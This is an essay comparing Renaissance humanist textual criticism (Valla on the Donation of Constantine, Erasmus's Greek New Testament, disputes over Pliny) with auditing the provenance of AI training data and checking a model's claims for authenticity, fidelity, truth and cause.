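# Returning to the sources: Renaissance textual scholarship as a model for auditing AI training data and AI claims

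## What going back to the sources means, and what is being checked

*Ad fontes*, Latin for "to the sources" (literally "to the springs"), was a slogan of the Renaissance humanists, scholars who revived the study of Greek and Roman literature in Europe between the fourteenth and sixteenth centuries. When a translation, a commentary or a legal document seemed doubtful, they looked for an older text and compared the two. People who examine artificial intelligence now do similar work. They compare the text collections that developers use to train AI models with the originals, check a model's statements against laws, letters and measurements, and try to find out which training texts made a model behave as it does. How much a comparison can prove depends on what the person making it wants to know.

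### The deer and the garden bed

The words *ad fontes* occur in Psalm 41 (42 in most modern Bibles) of the Vulgate, the Latin Bible of the medieval Western church. Douay-Rheims Bible Online's *Douay-Rheims + Latin Vulgate* prints the line as "Quemadmodum desiderat cervus ad fontes aquarum". The verse compares the soul's longing for God to a deer's longing for springs of water, but Jerome, who produced this Latin version, had already applied the image of the spring to correcting texts. In the preface to his *Revised Psalter according to the Greek text* (386), he told Paula and Eustochium, the mother and daughter who had asked for the work, that he had corrected the psalms once before, in Rome, and that copyists' errors had since grown back like thorns in a ploughed field. He expected envious or arrogant readers to reject the new correction and keep drinking from a muddy river instead of a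 pure spring.

Anyone who checks the slogan against the Vulgate may not find it. Blue Letter Bible's *Psalmi (Psalm) 42*, which is labelled Vulgate, has "sicut areola praeparata ad inrigationes aquarum" (like a garden bed ready for watering), with no deer and no springs. The wording differs because Jerome left two Latin psalters. According to Wissemann's *Das doppelte Psalterium der Vulgata* (2021), he revised an old Latin text using the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, and a few years later made a new translation from the Hebrew for a friend who wanted exact wording for disputes with Jewish scholars. The heading of Psalm 8 has "in finem" (unto the end) in the psalter from the Greek and "victori" (for the victor) in the psalter from the Hebrew. The deer verse appears under a heading with "in finem" and the garden bed verse under one with "pro victoria", so the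 garden bed verse very probably belongs to the translation from the Hebrew. Both verses are Jerome's, and the one closer to the source is not obviously better, since the King James translators also worked from the Hebrew and wrote of a hart and water brooks.

This puzzle involves most of the vocabulary of textual scholarship. A source is the text or record from which a later text, claim or behaviour is supposed to derive; here it is the Hebrew psalm. A gloss is any later layer on a source, whether a comment, translation, summary or paraphrase, and both of Jerome's psalters are glosses in this wide sense. A witness is a surviving copy that scholars use as evidence of what the original contained. Collation means comparing witnesses word by word to find where they differ.

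Jerome could draw on the Hexapla, an enormous work of comparison that the Christian scholar Origen made around the middle of the third century. It set out the Hebrew text, the same text in Greek letters and four Greek translations in six parallel columns. Origen put a horizontal stroke, the obelus, before words in the Septuagint that the Hebrew lacks. He put a star, the asterisk, before words that the Septuagint lacks and that he supplied from another Greek translation. A colon closed each marked passage. Jerome carried the signs over into his Latin. Wissemann shows that in Psalm 3 an obelus stands before the single word "eius" in a phrase about salvation in "his God", because the Hebrew has only "God". Readers could see word by word where the Septuagint and the Hebrew differed, as long as copyists kept the signs in place, and Jerome begged them to copy with care.

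### What the humanists complained of

The slogan "ad fontes" ("to the sources") owes much of its fame to *De Ratione Studii* (1511), a handbook for schoolmasters by the Dutch humanist Desiderius Erasmus. He advised the teacher to read far more widely than his pupils would and, above all, to hurry to the sources themselves, "ad fontes ipsos", by which he meant the Greeks and the ancients. He named Plato, Aristotle, Theophrastus and Plotinus among the philosophers, and Origen, Chrysostom and Basil among the theologians. So his advice was to read these authors in Greek, not to search archives for the oldest manuscripts. One English translation has only "must go straight to the Greeks" here, which loses the literal meaning of *fontes*, "springs", although it calls Greek literature a "limpid spring" elsewhere.

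The advice to return to the sources grew out of a complaint about how educated people read ancient writers. Heidelblog's *The Abiding Validity Of Ad Fontes* (2024) describes humanism as partly a response to theologians, lawyers and students of the arts who relied on curated collections of quotations. Quotations in these collections have lost their context, and often nobody has checked who wrote them. The article traces a saying credited to the Dominican theologian Thomas Aquinas back to a less famous Franciscan, Alexander of Hales, but adds that someone may well have used it earlier. Most searches of this kind likewise end at the earliest occurrence anyone has found, which may not be the origin.

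Commentary could obscure an author as thoroughly as excerpting. Erasmus disliked teachers who used a classic as an excuse to comment on every subject, and in logic he refused to go beyond Aristotle to what he considered the verbiage of the universities. Humanist lawyers similarly objected to the medieval jurists whose notes surrounded the texts of Roman law. They thought those jurists had moved away from what the texts meant in Rome as they adapted the law to practice.

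The defenders of the later layers had a case. Jacques Masson, a theologian at Louvain, held that the commentaries of the scholastic doctors contained the sense of scripture in its purest form. At the Council of Trent some bishops thought the Vulgate better than the Greek because it had had fifteen centuries of guided improvement. Ordinary advocates and notaries went on using the legal commentaries, which they knew and could easily get. What divided the two sides was whether the changes that pile up after a source are damage or improvement, and no comparison of texts can settle that by itself. It can only show that there are changes. (Developers who clean and rewrite text for AI training also regard their changes as improvements, and for their purposes they may be right.)

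The manuscripts that Petrarch and his successors found were often corrupt, and parts of them made no sense to their finders, so opening an older book was not enough. *Ad fontes*, a chapter on the German humanists as editors and translators, lists some of the rules that scholars worked out while comparing manuscripts: check whether a word fits the usage of its supposed time, prefer the older source to the later one, and give more credit to a difficult reading than to an obvious one. The reason for the last rule is that a tired copyist will often replace a strange word with a familiar one and seldom does the reverse. Lorenzo Valla and Erasmus became the best-known practitioners of this kind of editing. All these rules concern which text is the better evidence of what an author wrote, not whether the author was right.

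### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Systems that answer questions or write letters use these probabilities to choose their output one piece at a time.

The developer starts with a training corpus, all the text on which the model will train. Much of it usually consists of web pages saved by automatic crawlers, along with books, articles and computer code. Filtering programs then strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicates, and drop pages that a scoring program rates poorly. Some developers also have another model rewrite pages, for instance as questions and answers. The text used in training may therefore differ a good deal from what an author published. The crawler's saved page is a witness to the original, and the machine rewriting is a gloss on it. Good provenance,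 a documented history of where a text came from and what people did to it, would serve the same purpose as Jerome's obelus and asterisk. Where a developer keeps no such record, someone has to reconstruct the changes by comparing the training text with the original page, if that page still exists.

Training turns this text into numbers. A program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which begin at random values. For each position in the corpus the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the training program measures how badly it did with a quantity called the loss:

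L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, T is the number of tokens, θ is the full set of parameters, and the sum runs over every position. If the text "the letter is dated 12" is followed by "February", and the model gives "February" a probability of 0.2, that position adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum. At a probability of 0.5, it would add about 0.69. The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. It repeats this process, possibly over trillions of tokens. The model uses the same parameters for every text, so each batch changes numbers that earlier batches had already changed.

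The formula does not measure truth, so if the letter in the corpus has a false date, predicting that date lowers the model's loss just as it would if the date were true.

The developer then trains the model further to predict sample answers written by people or other models. Often the model next produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of a finished model's behaviour may therefore come from scores or another model's writing rather than from anything in the original corpus.

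A trained model stores numbers, not documents, and has no index that leads from a parameter back to a text. Models can still reproduce some passages word for word, but they compute the words afresh each time, which is one reason a trained model is not a copy in the sense familiar to editors of manuscripts. Many systems add a search program that fetches documents while the user waits and puts their text into the model's input. The user can then open and read those documents, but what the model learned in training also shapes the answer, and the page it cites may have contributed little.

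### Four questions about one date

"Checking the source" can mean answering any of four questions. Authenticity is whether a text comes from the author, time and place it is attributed to. Fidelity is whether a later version has the same content as the earlier one. Truth is whether that content is correct. Cause is whether this source produced this output. People confuse these questions because in easy cases they have the same answer.

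In an invented example, an archive in Florence has a letter dated 12 February 1461 from a merchant, Piero, to his brother in Bruges. An editor printed the letter in 1890, a website copied the edition, and a crawler saved the website for a training corpus. A user asks a model when Piero wrote to his brother about the lost ship, and the model answers "12 February 1461".

A historian first checks whether the letter is authentic. The paper is right for the period, the letter contains no words from a later time, and the handwriting matches Piero's account books, so the letter is genuine. This finding is about the document in the archive, and it would hold even if the model had answered 1561. Some parts of a book can be authentic when others are not. *O De ratione studii (ou Plano de estudos), de Erasmo de Rotterdam* (Pinto, 2009) recounts that the treatise in which Erasmus sent schoolmasters to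 the sources was first printed from a stolen copy. William Thale stole it in Ferrara and published Erasmus's text with a dedication that Erasmus had not written and that carried Thale's own name.

Next the historian compares the letter, the edition, the web page and the model's answer, and finds the same date in all four, so the answer is faithful word for word. But Florentines of the time began their year on 25 March, so Piero's February 1461 is February 1462 by modern reckoning. The model has repeated the date and misled the user. An answer of "12 February 1462" would have failed a word-for-word comparison but given the right meaning. Anyone who tests fidelity has to decide whether the words or the meaning should be preserved, and using a program that only compares strings of characters means choosing the words. If the model repeated the original date and added that it follows the Florentine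 calendar, its answer would be faithful to both.

The date on the letter may still be wrong. Suppose the harbour office's register shows that news of the wreck reached Florence only on 20 February, and that Piero, who had been slow to warn his brother, put an earlier date on the letter. The letter is genuine and every later version is faithful, but the date is false. Collation could not have exposed this, because every copy goes back to a sheet that was wrong from the start. It took separate primary evidence, meaning the record closest to the matter in question, which for the arrival of news is the register, not the letter. Conversely, a forger who had read the register could have put an accurate date on a fake letter.

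The remaining question is whether a particular source caused the model's answer. Erasmus thought it easy to trace a Latin poet's direct borrowings by comparing him with his Greek predecessors, but he was thinking of a few authors whom a well-read teacher might know almost by heart. A training corpus can contain trillions of tokens. The website with Piero's letter may have been in it without affecting the answer, because a family-history forum repeated the same date two hundred times or a novel about the shipwreck used it. A search of the corpus would find all three but would not show which of them mattered. To test this, a developer could train the model again without the website, preferably several times, since training involves chance. If the answer stayed the same, the other texts were enough to produce it, though the website might also have contributed. If the date disappeared from the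 answers in run after run, the developer would have good evidence that the model learned it from the website, but this would not change the fact that Piero wrote his letter after 20 February.

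## Renaissance cases in which the older text settled the question

The Donation of Constantine is a forged decree in the name of the Roman emperor Constantine, who died in 337. In it, he thanks Pope Sylvester I for baptising him and curing him of leprosy, and rewards the pope with the Lateran palace, a golden crown, authority over the other great bishops, and the government of Rome, Italy and "the western regions". He also announces that he will move his court to Byzantium. Medieval popes relied on the decree in quarrels with emperors and kings. The humanist Lorenzo Valla refuted it in 1440. In the same years he began to compare the Latin New Testament with the Greek, work that Erasmus later took up. Unlike the dispute over the Donation, which was about authenticity, the corrections to the New Testament were mostly about fidelity. Few people doubted that the gospels were genuine, but the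 Latin did not always match the Greek.

### The decree and its critic

The historian Christopher Coleman's edition, *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922), prints Valla's attack in Latin and English. Coleman thinks a forger wrote the Donation soon after the middle of the eighth century, most probably under Pope Paul I (757–767). The papacy was then breaking away from the emperor in Constantinople, and the Donation gave the papacy a legal title to powers it had already taken over. At least ten popes cited the document. Most lawyers knew it from the *Decretum*, Gratian's twelfth-century collection of church law, to which somebody else had added it.

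Valla had a political interest in the question. He was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting Pope Eugenius IV over Italian territory. Renna (2014), in *Lorenzo Valla and the Donation of Constantine in Historical Context, 1439–40*, argues that Valla also hoped to draw the German king Frederick III into Italian affairs. Nicholas of Cusa had rejected the decree about seven years earlier, and Coleman thinks Nicholas handled part of the subject better. But Valla's treatise was longer and much livelier, and it was the one that convinced people. Once it was in print, even the papacy could hardly ignore it. *De donatione Constantini quid ueri habeat*, the edition by the German humanist Ulrich von Hutten, has an introduction addressed to Pope Leo X.

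### Would he have given it, and could he?

Valla wrote the treatise as a speech for the prosecution and began with the people involved. He argued that rulers try to enlarge their territory, and that Constantine had fought foreign peoples and his own relatives for his. Constantine also had sons who expected to inherit it. Valla invented speeches in which the sons plead with their father, the Senate threatens revolt, and Sylvester refuses the gift because a pope who governed provinces would have to collect taxes, wage wars and shed blood. Valla answered the argument that Constantine was grateful for his cure with the biblical story of Naaman, a Syrian who offered presents, but not half of what he owned, when the prophet Elisha cured him of leprosy.

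Valla argued that an emperor had no legal right to diminish the empire of the Roman people, and that a priest had no right to accept it. Even a valid charter would not have been enough, because whoever grants a province also has to hand it over. The old governors leave, and the new ruler appoints others. Valla asked who Sylvester's governors had been, and nobody could name one.

Except for the one about the missing governors, these arguments don't depend on an older text. They rest on some knowledge of Roman government and of how rulers usually behave, which makes them weak, because emperors have done foolish and illegal things. If Constantine had no right to give Italy away, the gift was void, but he could still have signed the decree. Valla also made the gift harder to believe by taking the western regions to include Gaul, Spain, Germany and Britain, as other readers of his time did. According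 to Coleman, the eighth-century writer meant the Italian peninsula with its northern regions and nearby islands, and probably did not think of the other countries at all.

### What the records lack

The question about the governors leads to better evidence, since a good deal of writing survives from the fourth century. Historians had preserved the names of Roman consuls, Athenian commanders and Persian kings, Valla pointed out, but nothing about a papal government of the West or about whoever put an end to it. He quoted Eutropius, who took part in the emperor Julian's Persian war and wrote a short history of Rome. Eutropius reports that Julian's successor Jovian gave up Roman territory to make peace with Persia, and adds that this had never happened since the founding of the state. Jovian made that peace in 363, only a generation after Constantine's death. Valla also owned many coins of the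 Christian emperors with Latin inscriptions. A pope who governed Rome would have issued his own, yet nobody had ever seen or mentioned one. (Coins have the further advantage that no copyist could have altered them.)

A writer's silence about an event is evidence against it only if he would be expected to mention it. Eutropius could hardly have overlooked the loss of half the empire, though he would not have mentioned a bishop's purchase of a vineyard.

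Valla's most direct check was on a citation. The chapter in the *Decretum* cites as its source the Acts of Sylvester, a life of the pope that was read aloud in many cathedrals on his feast day. Valla wrote that he had seen thousands of copies. The chapter opens with a real sentence from the Acts, about a privilege that Constantine granted on the fourth day after his baptism, but somebody then added the gift of Rome and the West, which is not in the Acts. Valla also found that the oldest copies of the *Decretum* lacked the chapter. He did need older texts for this argument, and anyone with the same books could repeat the search. He added that he would not have believed in the gift even if the Acts had contained it, because the Acts also describe a serpent under Rome whose breath killed the citizens.

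Valla was less careful with evidence that suited him. He announced a mortal blow to his opponents, but it rested partly on a letter from Pope Melchiades, Sylvester's predecessor, about a palace and some estates that Constantine had given the church. If the letter was right, the real gift was earlier and far smaller. The letter was in the same *Decretum* as the Donation, and Coleman calls it just as palpable a forgery. Valla combined it with the claim that Constantine had been a Christian since boyhood, citing Eusebius's church history. He seems not to have known Eusebius's *Life of Constantine*, which places the conversion in 312. Valla reached the right conclusion partly from a forgery, and it held up because his other arguments did not depend on the letter.

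### Satraps at Rome

The treatise is famous among historians mainly for its argument from language. In the forged decree, Constantine acts "together with all our satraps", the Senate, the nobles and the people. Satraps, whom the forger placed ahead of the Senate, were provincial governors in ancient Persia. Valla asked who had ever heard of satraps in Roman councils, and wrote that he could not remember reading of one at Rome or in any Roman province. He then compared the phrase with the formulas on old stones, bronze tablets and coins, which have S. C., for "by decree of the Senate", or S. P. Q. R., for "the Senate and the Roman People".

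If Constantine's secretaries had written the decree, it should have used titles that Roman officials held in his time. The decree mentions satraps, but Valla had not met a Roman satrap in any of the many Roman authors and inscriptions he had read. Therefore somebody else probably wrote it, at a time when people used the word differently. The argument was vulnerable because Valla relied on what he remembered reading, and one genuine fourth-century decree with satraps in it would have refuted him. Later research made the argument much stronger. Paul Scheffer-Boichorst, a German historian who studied the language of the Donation in detail, found that writers used the word for high officials at Rome only in the middle of the eighth century, as Coleman reports. His finding also gives an approximate date for the forgery. Valla never tried to date it, and Pugliese (1991), in *The Power of the Text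 in Humanist Culture*, notes that he did not ask who the forger was or where he worked.

Valla noticed other clues to the date but took them for the forger's stupidity. In classical Latin *seu* means "or", but the Donation often uses it to mean "and", and Valla ridiculed the forger for confusing the two. Eighth-century writers commonly used *seu* this way. Coleman lists about twenty such words and phrases, many of them typical of the papal writing office in the 750s and 760s. One passage is very close to a letter that Paul I sent in 757. Because Valla compared the decree with the Latin of antiquity, he could see that its language did not fit Constantine's court, but he could not tell which period it came from.

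A reader can check some of Valla's objections with little more than the decree itself. It ranks Constantinople among the four great sees below Rome, but later in the text Constantine is still planning to build a city in his own name near Byzantium. Quoting the proverb that liars need good memories, Valla objected that the city could not have had a name or a bishop of that rank before Constantine founded it.

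Valla had no older version of the Donation to check it against, because no genuine decree had ever existed. Testing whether a document is authentic requires looking at other texts and objects from its supposed period.

### Steuco's reply

Agostino Steuco (1497–1548), a bishop and Vatican librarian, wrote the most learned answer to Valla a century later, in two books published in 1547 as *Contra Laurentium Vallam, De falsa Donatione Constantini libri duo*. Delph (1996), in *Valla Grammaticus, Agostino Steuco, and the Donation of Constantine*, explains that Steuco dismissed Valla as a mere grammarian but used the most advanced textual criticism of his day against him. Delph concludes that Steuco cast doubt on Valla's procedures without successfully defending the Donation.

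Those procedures had faults, and Coleman's notes show which conclusions they damage. Imre Boba points out that the Donation is the last part of a longer work, the *Constitutum Constantini*. Valla worked from the abridged text in a poor copy of the *Decretum*. In that copy the emperor's household included *concubitores*, people who sleep together, where better copies have a word for guards, and Valla made a coarse joke about it. His copy also described the people as subject to the Roman church, where better copies have them subject to the emperor or to Rome, and he asked how a decree could make people subject if they were subject already. In both places Valla blamed the forger for what was probably a copyist's mistake. He could have avoided this by collating several copies first.

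Valla's main argument against the Donation still holds. A defender could correct his copy in dozens of places and still not get a document that Constantine could have issued. The full text also mentions satraps, in three places. It still lists Constantinople among the great sees before the city was founded, and no fourth-century writer mentions the gift. Valla had also objected that the date at the end gives Constantine and his colleague Gallicanus a fourth consulship each. He was wrong on one detail, because the best text does not make it Gallicanus's fourth, but Coleman says there is no record of any such consulship.

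### Penance or repentance

The Latin New Testament was a translation from the Greek, so everyone knew which text had come first. Valla had no such advantage with the Donation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lorenzo Valla*, he was the first to compare Jerome's translation with the Greek text, although he could consult only later copies of both.

One of the words he questioned was *paenitentia*. In Matthew 4:17, when Jesus begins to preach, the Vulgate has him say *paenitentiam agite*, which English Catholics translated as "Do penance". The Greek verb is *metanoeite*, from *metanoia*, a change of mind or heart, and the King James Version translates it as "Repent". Jerome's translation was defensible when he used it, because *paenitentia* could mean regret in older Latin. But by Valla's time the word was also the name of a sacrament, in which a Christian confessed to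 a priest, received absolution and performed works to make amends. A reader who knew only the Latin could easily think that Jesus had commanded the sacrament.

The comparison with the Greek shows that this verse commands a change of heart and does not mention a priest or works of satisfaction, so theologians could no longer use it to prove the sacrament of penance. They could still defend the sacrament from other verses or from the church's tradition. Christianity Today's *Church History's Biggest Hoax* (2001) therefore goes further than the Greek supports when it sums up Valla's note as a suggestion that the whole system of penance and indulgences rested on a mistranslation. The correction still mattered. In 1517 Martin Luther opened his Ninety-five Theses with this command of Jesus, and in the second thesis he denied that it could refer to the sacrament of penance.

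### Erasmus prints the Greek

Erasmus found a copy of Valla's notes near Louvain and published them in 1505. In 1516 he published the *Novum Instrumentum* in Basel. It was the first Greek New Testament to be both printed and published, and it had his own revised Latin on the facing pages. He cared most about the Latin. Henk Jan de Jonge, in *Erasmus's Translation of the New Testament* (2016), explains that Erasmus wanted to give theologians a clearer and more correct Latin text for study, not to replace the Vulgate, and that he translated for meaning rather than word for word. He printed the Greek so that readers who knew the language could check his translation.

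How well Erasmus could correct the Latin New Testament depended on his Greek manuscripts, which were not very old. Heide (2023), in *Erasmus and the Search for the Original Text of the New Testament*, lists eight, the earliest from the tenth or eleventh century. Most came from the Dominican library in Basel, and a cardinal had brought them from Constantinople. They were evidence of the Greek text independent of the Latin, though about a thousand years younger than the original books.

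Erasmus did not always follow his Greek manuscripts. In the account of Paul's conversion in Acts 9, he added to his Greek text the words about kicking against the pricks and Paul's trembling question about what he should do. None of his Greek manuscripts had the passage there, but the printed Latin Bibles did. He admitted in his notes that most Greek copies lacked it. Anyone who read only his printed text would have thought the passage was Greek evidence supporting the Latin, when Erasmus had taken it from the Latin.

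### The Johannine Comma

The fiercest dispute was about a passage in the First Epistle of John (5:7–8), which scholars call the Johannine Comma, from an old word for a short clause. In the longer version, the Father, the Word and the Holy Ghost bear witness in heaven, "and these three are one", and the spirit, the water and the blood bear witness on earth. The shorter version has only the spirit, the water and the blood. Western theologians valued the longer version because no other passage in the Bible states the doctrine of the Trinity so plainly.

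Erasmus left the heavenly witnesses out of his editions of 1516 and 1519 because they were not in his Greek manuscripts. Grantley McDonald describes the reaction in *Erasmus and the Johannine Comma* (2016). Opponents accused Erasmus of promoting Arianism, the ancient heresy that the Son was not fully equal to the Father. His chief critics were the English cleric Edward Lee and the Spanish textual scholar Stunica. Theologians resented the idea that a man who knew Greek might understand the Bible better than they did.

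In 1522 Erasmus printed the Comma in his third edition. By then he had learned of a Greek manuscript in England that contained it, now called Codex Montfortianus. Heide dates this manuscript to about 1520 and thinks its scribe, a monk named Roy, most likely wrote it to supply the missing evidence. Erasmus did not think the passage genuine. He noticed that the manuscript lacked the words "and these three agree in one" at the end of verse 8, which nearly all Greek copies have, and that "father", "word" and "spirit" had no definite article, which Greek would normally require. Latin has no articles, so a scribe translating from Latin could easily leave them out. Erasmus said he printed the passage because he did not want to give anyone a reason to criticise him.

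According to the documentary evidence, Erasmus restored the Comma because a new manuscript had turned up and he wanted to deprive his critics of an excuse. In a popular version of the story, he had promised to restore it if anyone could show him a Greek manuscript that contained it, and then had to keep his word. McDonald went back to the original polemics for *Biblical Criticism in Early Modern Europe* (2016) and found that this promise is a legend, which served various religious parties from the late seventeenth century onwards. The historian Dirk van Miert, who reviewed the book, calls this its most salient result. He blames a long series of authors who repeated and rephrased one another without reading the primary sources.

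Later editions made the passage harder to recognise as a translation. In 1522 Erasmus supplied the clause that Codex Montfortianus lacked, and in his fourth and fifth editions he inserted the missing articles. These changes improved the Greek but removed two of the signs that had made him suspicious. A reader with only a late edition would have seen a smoother and more convincing text than the manuscript's.

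The King James Version includes the Comma, but Luther, who translated from a text of the earlier kind, left it out of his German New Testament of 1522. The Spanish Inquisition tried to reach agreement on it in 1527 and failed. The controversy died down only in the nineteenth century, and textual scholars now broadly agree that the passage is not original. McDonald records that some fundamentalist Christians still defend it.

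### The last verses of Revelation

Erasmus had only one Greek manuscript of Revelation, borrowed from the German scholar Johannes Reuchlin. The biblical text was scattered in short pieces through a commentary by Archbishop Andrew of Caesarea, and signs in the margin showed where each piece began. In chapter 21 the scribe had put a sign in the wrong place. As Heide shows, Erasmus's edition therefore prints a line of Andrew's commentary as scripture, and the King James Version still has its words about the nations "of them which are saved".

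A leaf was also missing near the end, so the biblical text broke off at Revelation 22:16, a few verses before the close of the book. *Erasmus and the Final Verses of Revelation*, by the New Testament scholar Jeffrey Stivason in Reformation21, quotes Erasmus's replies to Edward Lee. Erasmus wrote that he had not wanted to leave a gap, so "I supplied the Greek out of our Latin version". He added that he had disclosed this in his notes so that anyone with a better manuscript could correct him. He would not have dared to do the same in the gospels or the apostolic letters, he explained, but the language of Revelation was simple and the passage was only its conclusion. In one reply he put the loss at a line or two, whereas modern scholars count five or six verses.

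Scholars have worked out from the printed text which words Erasmus supplied. Samuel Tregelles and Frederick Scrivener, two leading textual critics of the nineteenth century, both concluded that he had translated from the Vulgate. Scrivener noted that parts of the Greek he supplied are in no known Greek manuscript, yet remained in the standard printed text. Heide agrees and traces one example in Revelation 22:19, which warns that God will take away a person's share in the tree of life. The Latin for "tree" is *ligno*, but at some point a copyist wrote *libro*, "book". A Latin Bible of 1512 has *libro* in the text and *ligno* in the margin. Erasmus translated the wrong word into Greek, later editors kept it, and the King James Version has "book of life". In 1734 the German scholar Johann Albrecht Bengel restored "tree" in an edition for which he could use a fifth-century Greek manuscript, Codex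 Alexandrinus.

A minority of writers who defend the traditional Greek text on religious grounds dispute this account. In 2016 Chris Thomas argued that Erasmus put the Latin in only as a placeholder, and that the printers replaced it with Greek from an edition by the Aldine press in Venice. He relied on a passage in which Erasmus says he asked friends in Basel to do this. But, as Stivason points out, the Aldine edition came out in 1518, two years after Erasmus's first edition, so the request must belong to a later revision. Thomas's theory also conflicts with Erasmus's plain statement that he had translated from the Latin. Edward Hills, who defended the King James Version, accepted that Erasmus had translated the verses back into Greek, corrected some of his Greek in the fourth edition and overlooked the rest.

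The request would have done little good in any case, because the Aldine editors had largely reprinted the New Testament from Erasmus's own first edition. His friends would mostly have found his own Greek at the end of Revelation.

### When an older text is enough

All the successful corrections depended on witnesses that were older than the disputed wording and independent of it. Eutropius and the imperial coins were independent of the forger of the Donation, as were the Greek manuscripts without the Comma of the Latin passage. Codex Montfortianus and the Aldine edition appeared to be additional witnesses but added no further support, because the Comma in the manuscript came from the Latin and the Aldine text came from Erasmus. Editors have rules for detecting such dependence. The forged letter of Melchiades shows that an apparently older document needs testing too, and some Renaissance forgers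 imitated ancient sources well enough to deceive good scholars.

Someone also had to know how people used the language at the time. Most of Valla's opponents could read the word "satraps" as well as he could, but they had not read enough Roman documents to find it odd. Valla knew ancient Latin far better than eighth-century Latin, so he missed the best evidence for the date of the forgery.

Older texts settled only narrow questions about wording or date. Erasmus could show that the Greek manuscripts lacked a sentence about the Trinity, and Luther thought it a clumsy addition. Both men still believed in the Trinity, for which Christians also cite other passages. Valla proved that Constantine had not given Rome to the popes, but this did not settle whether they ought to govern it, and they continued to do so, with interruptions, until 1870.

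## Renaissance cases in which a recovered text was genuine but wrong, or old-looking but forged

Physicians who took their remedies from ancient books had to ask whether the books were right, because a sentence that every scribe had copied perfectly might still harm a patient. Erasmus did not have to ask this about the Greek gospels when he compared the Latin with them. In the 1490s Italian scholars quarrelled over whether the mistakes in Pliny's *Natural History* were the scribes' or Pliny's own. Fifty years later the anatomist Andreas Vesalius compared Galen's writings with human bodies. Historians wanted older sources than anyone possessed, and in 1498 the friar Annius of Viterbo published some that he had forged.

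### Ivy, rockrose and sparrows

Pliny the Elder, a Roman official who died in AD 79, compiled his thirty-seven-book encyclopedia from earlier writers, most of them Greek. Physicians still relied on it fourteen centuries later. This worried Niccolò Leoniceno (1428–1524), who taught medicine at Ferrara and was one of the best Greek scholars of his time. Cristofolini (2021) explains in *Nicolò Leoniceno* that a doctor who misunderstood Pliny's plant names could give a patient the wrong herb.

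The quarrel began in 1490, according to Jerome Bylebyl's biographical entry *Leoniceno, Nicolò*. Leoniceno sent the humanist Angelo Poliziano a critique of the Persian physician Ibn Sina (Avicenna), and remarked in passing that Pliny had confused ivy with cistus, or rockrose. Poliziano praised the attack on Ibn Sina but politely defended Pliny. Leoniceno answered with a tract on the errors of Pliny and others in medicine, which was printed in Ferrara on 18 December 1492, according to TEXT-inc's *De Plinii et aliorum in medicina erroribus*.

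The passage concerns ladanum, a resin that physicians used mainly for diseases of the lungs and airways. It comes from cistus, but Pliny attributed it to *hedera*, ivy. Leoniceno argued that Pliny had confused the Greek words for ivy, *kissos*, and cistus, *kistos*. Poliziano replied with quotations from Ovid and argued that Leoniceno had misread Pliny, who seems to tell the two plants apart elsewhere. The Venetian humanist Ermolao Barbaro added that Paul of Aegina, a Greek physician of the seventh century, also used the name of ivy for cistus. Cristofolini finds this defence weak, because Pliny influenced so many later writers that they probably inherited the confusion from him. That is easy to believe of Latin authors, but Paul wrote in Greek, and someone would still have to show how a Latin mistake reached him.

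The words themselves are better evidence. A scribe copying Pliny's Latin would have seen *hedera*, which does not look like any name for cistus. The two plants' names resemble each other only in Greek, so the confusion probably arose when somebody was reading or copying a Greek book. That person may have been Pliny, or a scribe whose faulty Greek copy Pliny used. Either way, the mistake would have been in Pliny's own manuscript.

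It would then be an author's error, present when the author finished the text, rather than a copyist's error introduced later. An editor who removes a copyist's error brings the text closer to what Pliny wrote. Removing Pliny's own error makes the book more accurate, but it falsifies the record of what he wrote and hides from readers that he was unreliable about ivy.

Another of Leoniceno's examples is harder to blame on a scribe. Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus and the Greek physician Dioscorides both compare the leaves of the Heraclean poppy with those of *strouthion*, soapwort. But *strouthion* also means a bird, and Pliny describes a plant whose leaves look like sparrows from a distance. He had apparently picked the wrong meaning, and perhaps he added the distance because the comparison made no sense to him. He also wrote that several herbs of the mint family resemble a leek, *prason*,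 where the Greeks must have meant horehound, *prasion*.

Readers could check some of Pliny's statements just by looking at the plant. He wrote that *quinquefolium*, "five-leaf", produces strawberries, but a strawberry leaf has three leaflets. Pliny must have known strawberries, so Cristofolini attributes the error to a slip of the pen.

### What the copyists had done to Pliny

Barbaro thought scholars should clear away the scribes' mistakes before they blamed Pliny. His *Castigationes Plinianae* ("Corrections to Pliny") proposed about 5,000 changes to the text. Cristofolini thinks Leoniceno's tract provoked Barbaro to add replies, in which he never names Leoniceno. Biblissima's *Castigationes Plinianæ* lists two dates for the book, 24 November 1492 and 13 February 1493, and the first is more than three weeks before Leoniceno's tract was printed. Barbaro must therefore have read the criticisms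 in manuscript or answered them in the later part.

He was right about many passages. In books 21 and 22 Pliny describes a herb called *lasine*, and in book 24 one called *lagine*, with the same medical uses. Leoniceno trusted his own copy too much and accused Pliny of giving one plant two names. Barbaro suggested that Pliny had used one name and a scribe had miswritten a letter, which is a much simpler explanation.

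Corrections of this kind are conjectures that usually can't be tested, but a manuscript found three centuries later supported one of them. Early editions of Pliny's list of fish in book 32 had the meaningless word *horus*. An anonymous reader wrote "sorus, vel sauris" in the margin of a copy printed in 1481, as Hermann Walter describes in *An Illustrated Incunable of Pliny's Natural History in the Biblioteca Palatina, Parma*. Walter thinks the reader probably took the idea from Athenaeus, a Greek author first printed in 1514. In 1831 Ludwig von Jan discovered a manuscript in Bamberg that has *saurus*, a horse mackerel. Carrara and Marcelli, in *La fortuna di Plinio dalla tarda antichità all'epoca moderna*, say it was made at Aachen in the early ninth century. It is the only one of the older manuscripts to contain the last six books. The annotator could not have known this manuscript, so it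 independently supports his guess.

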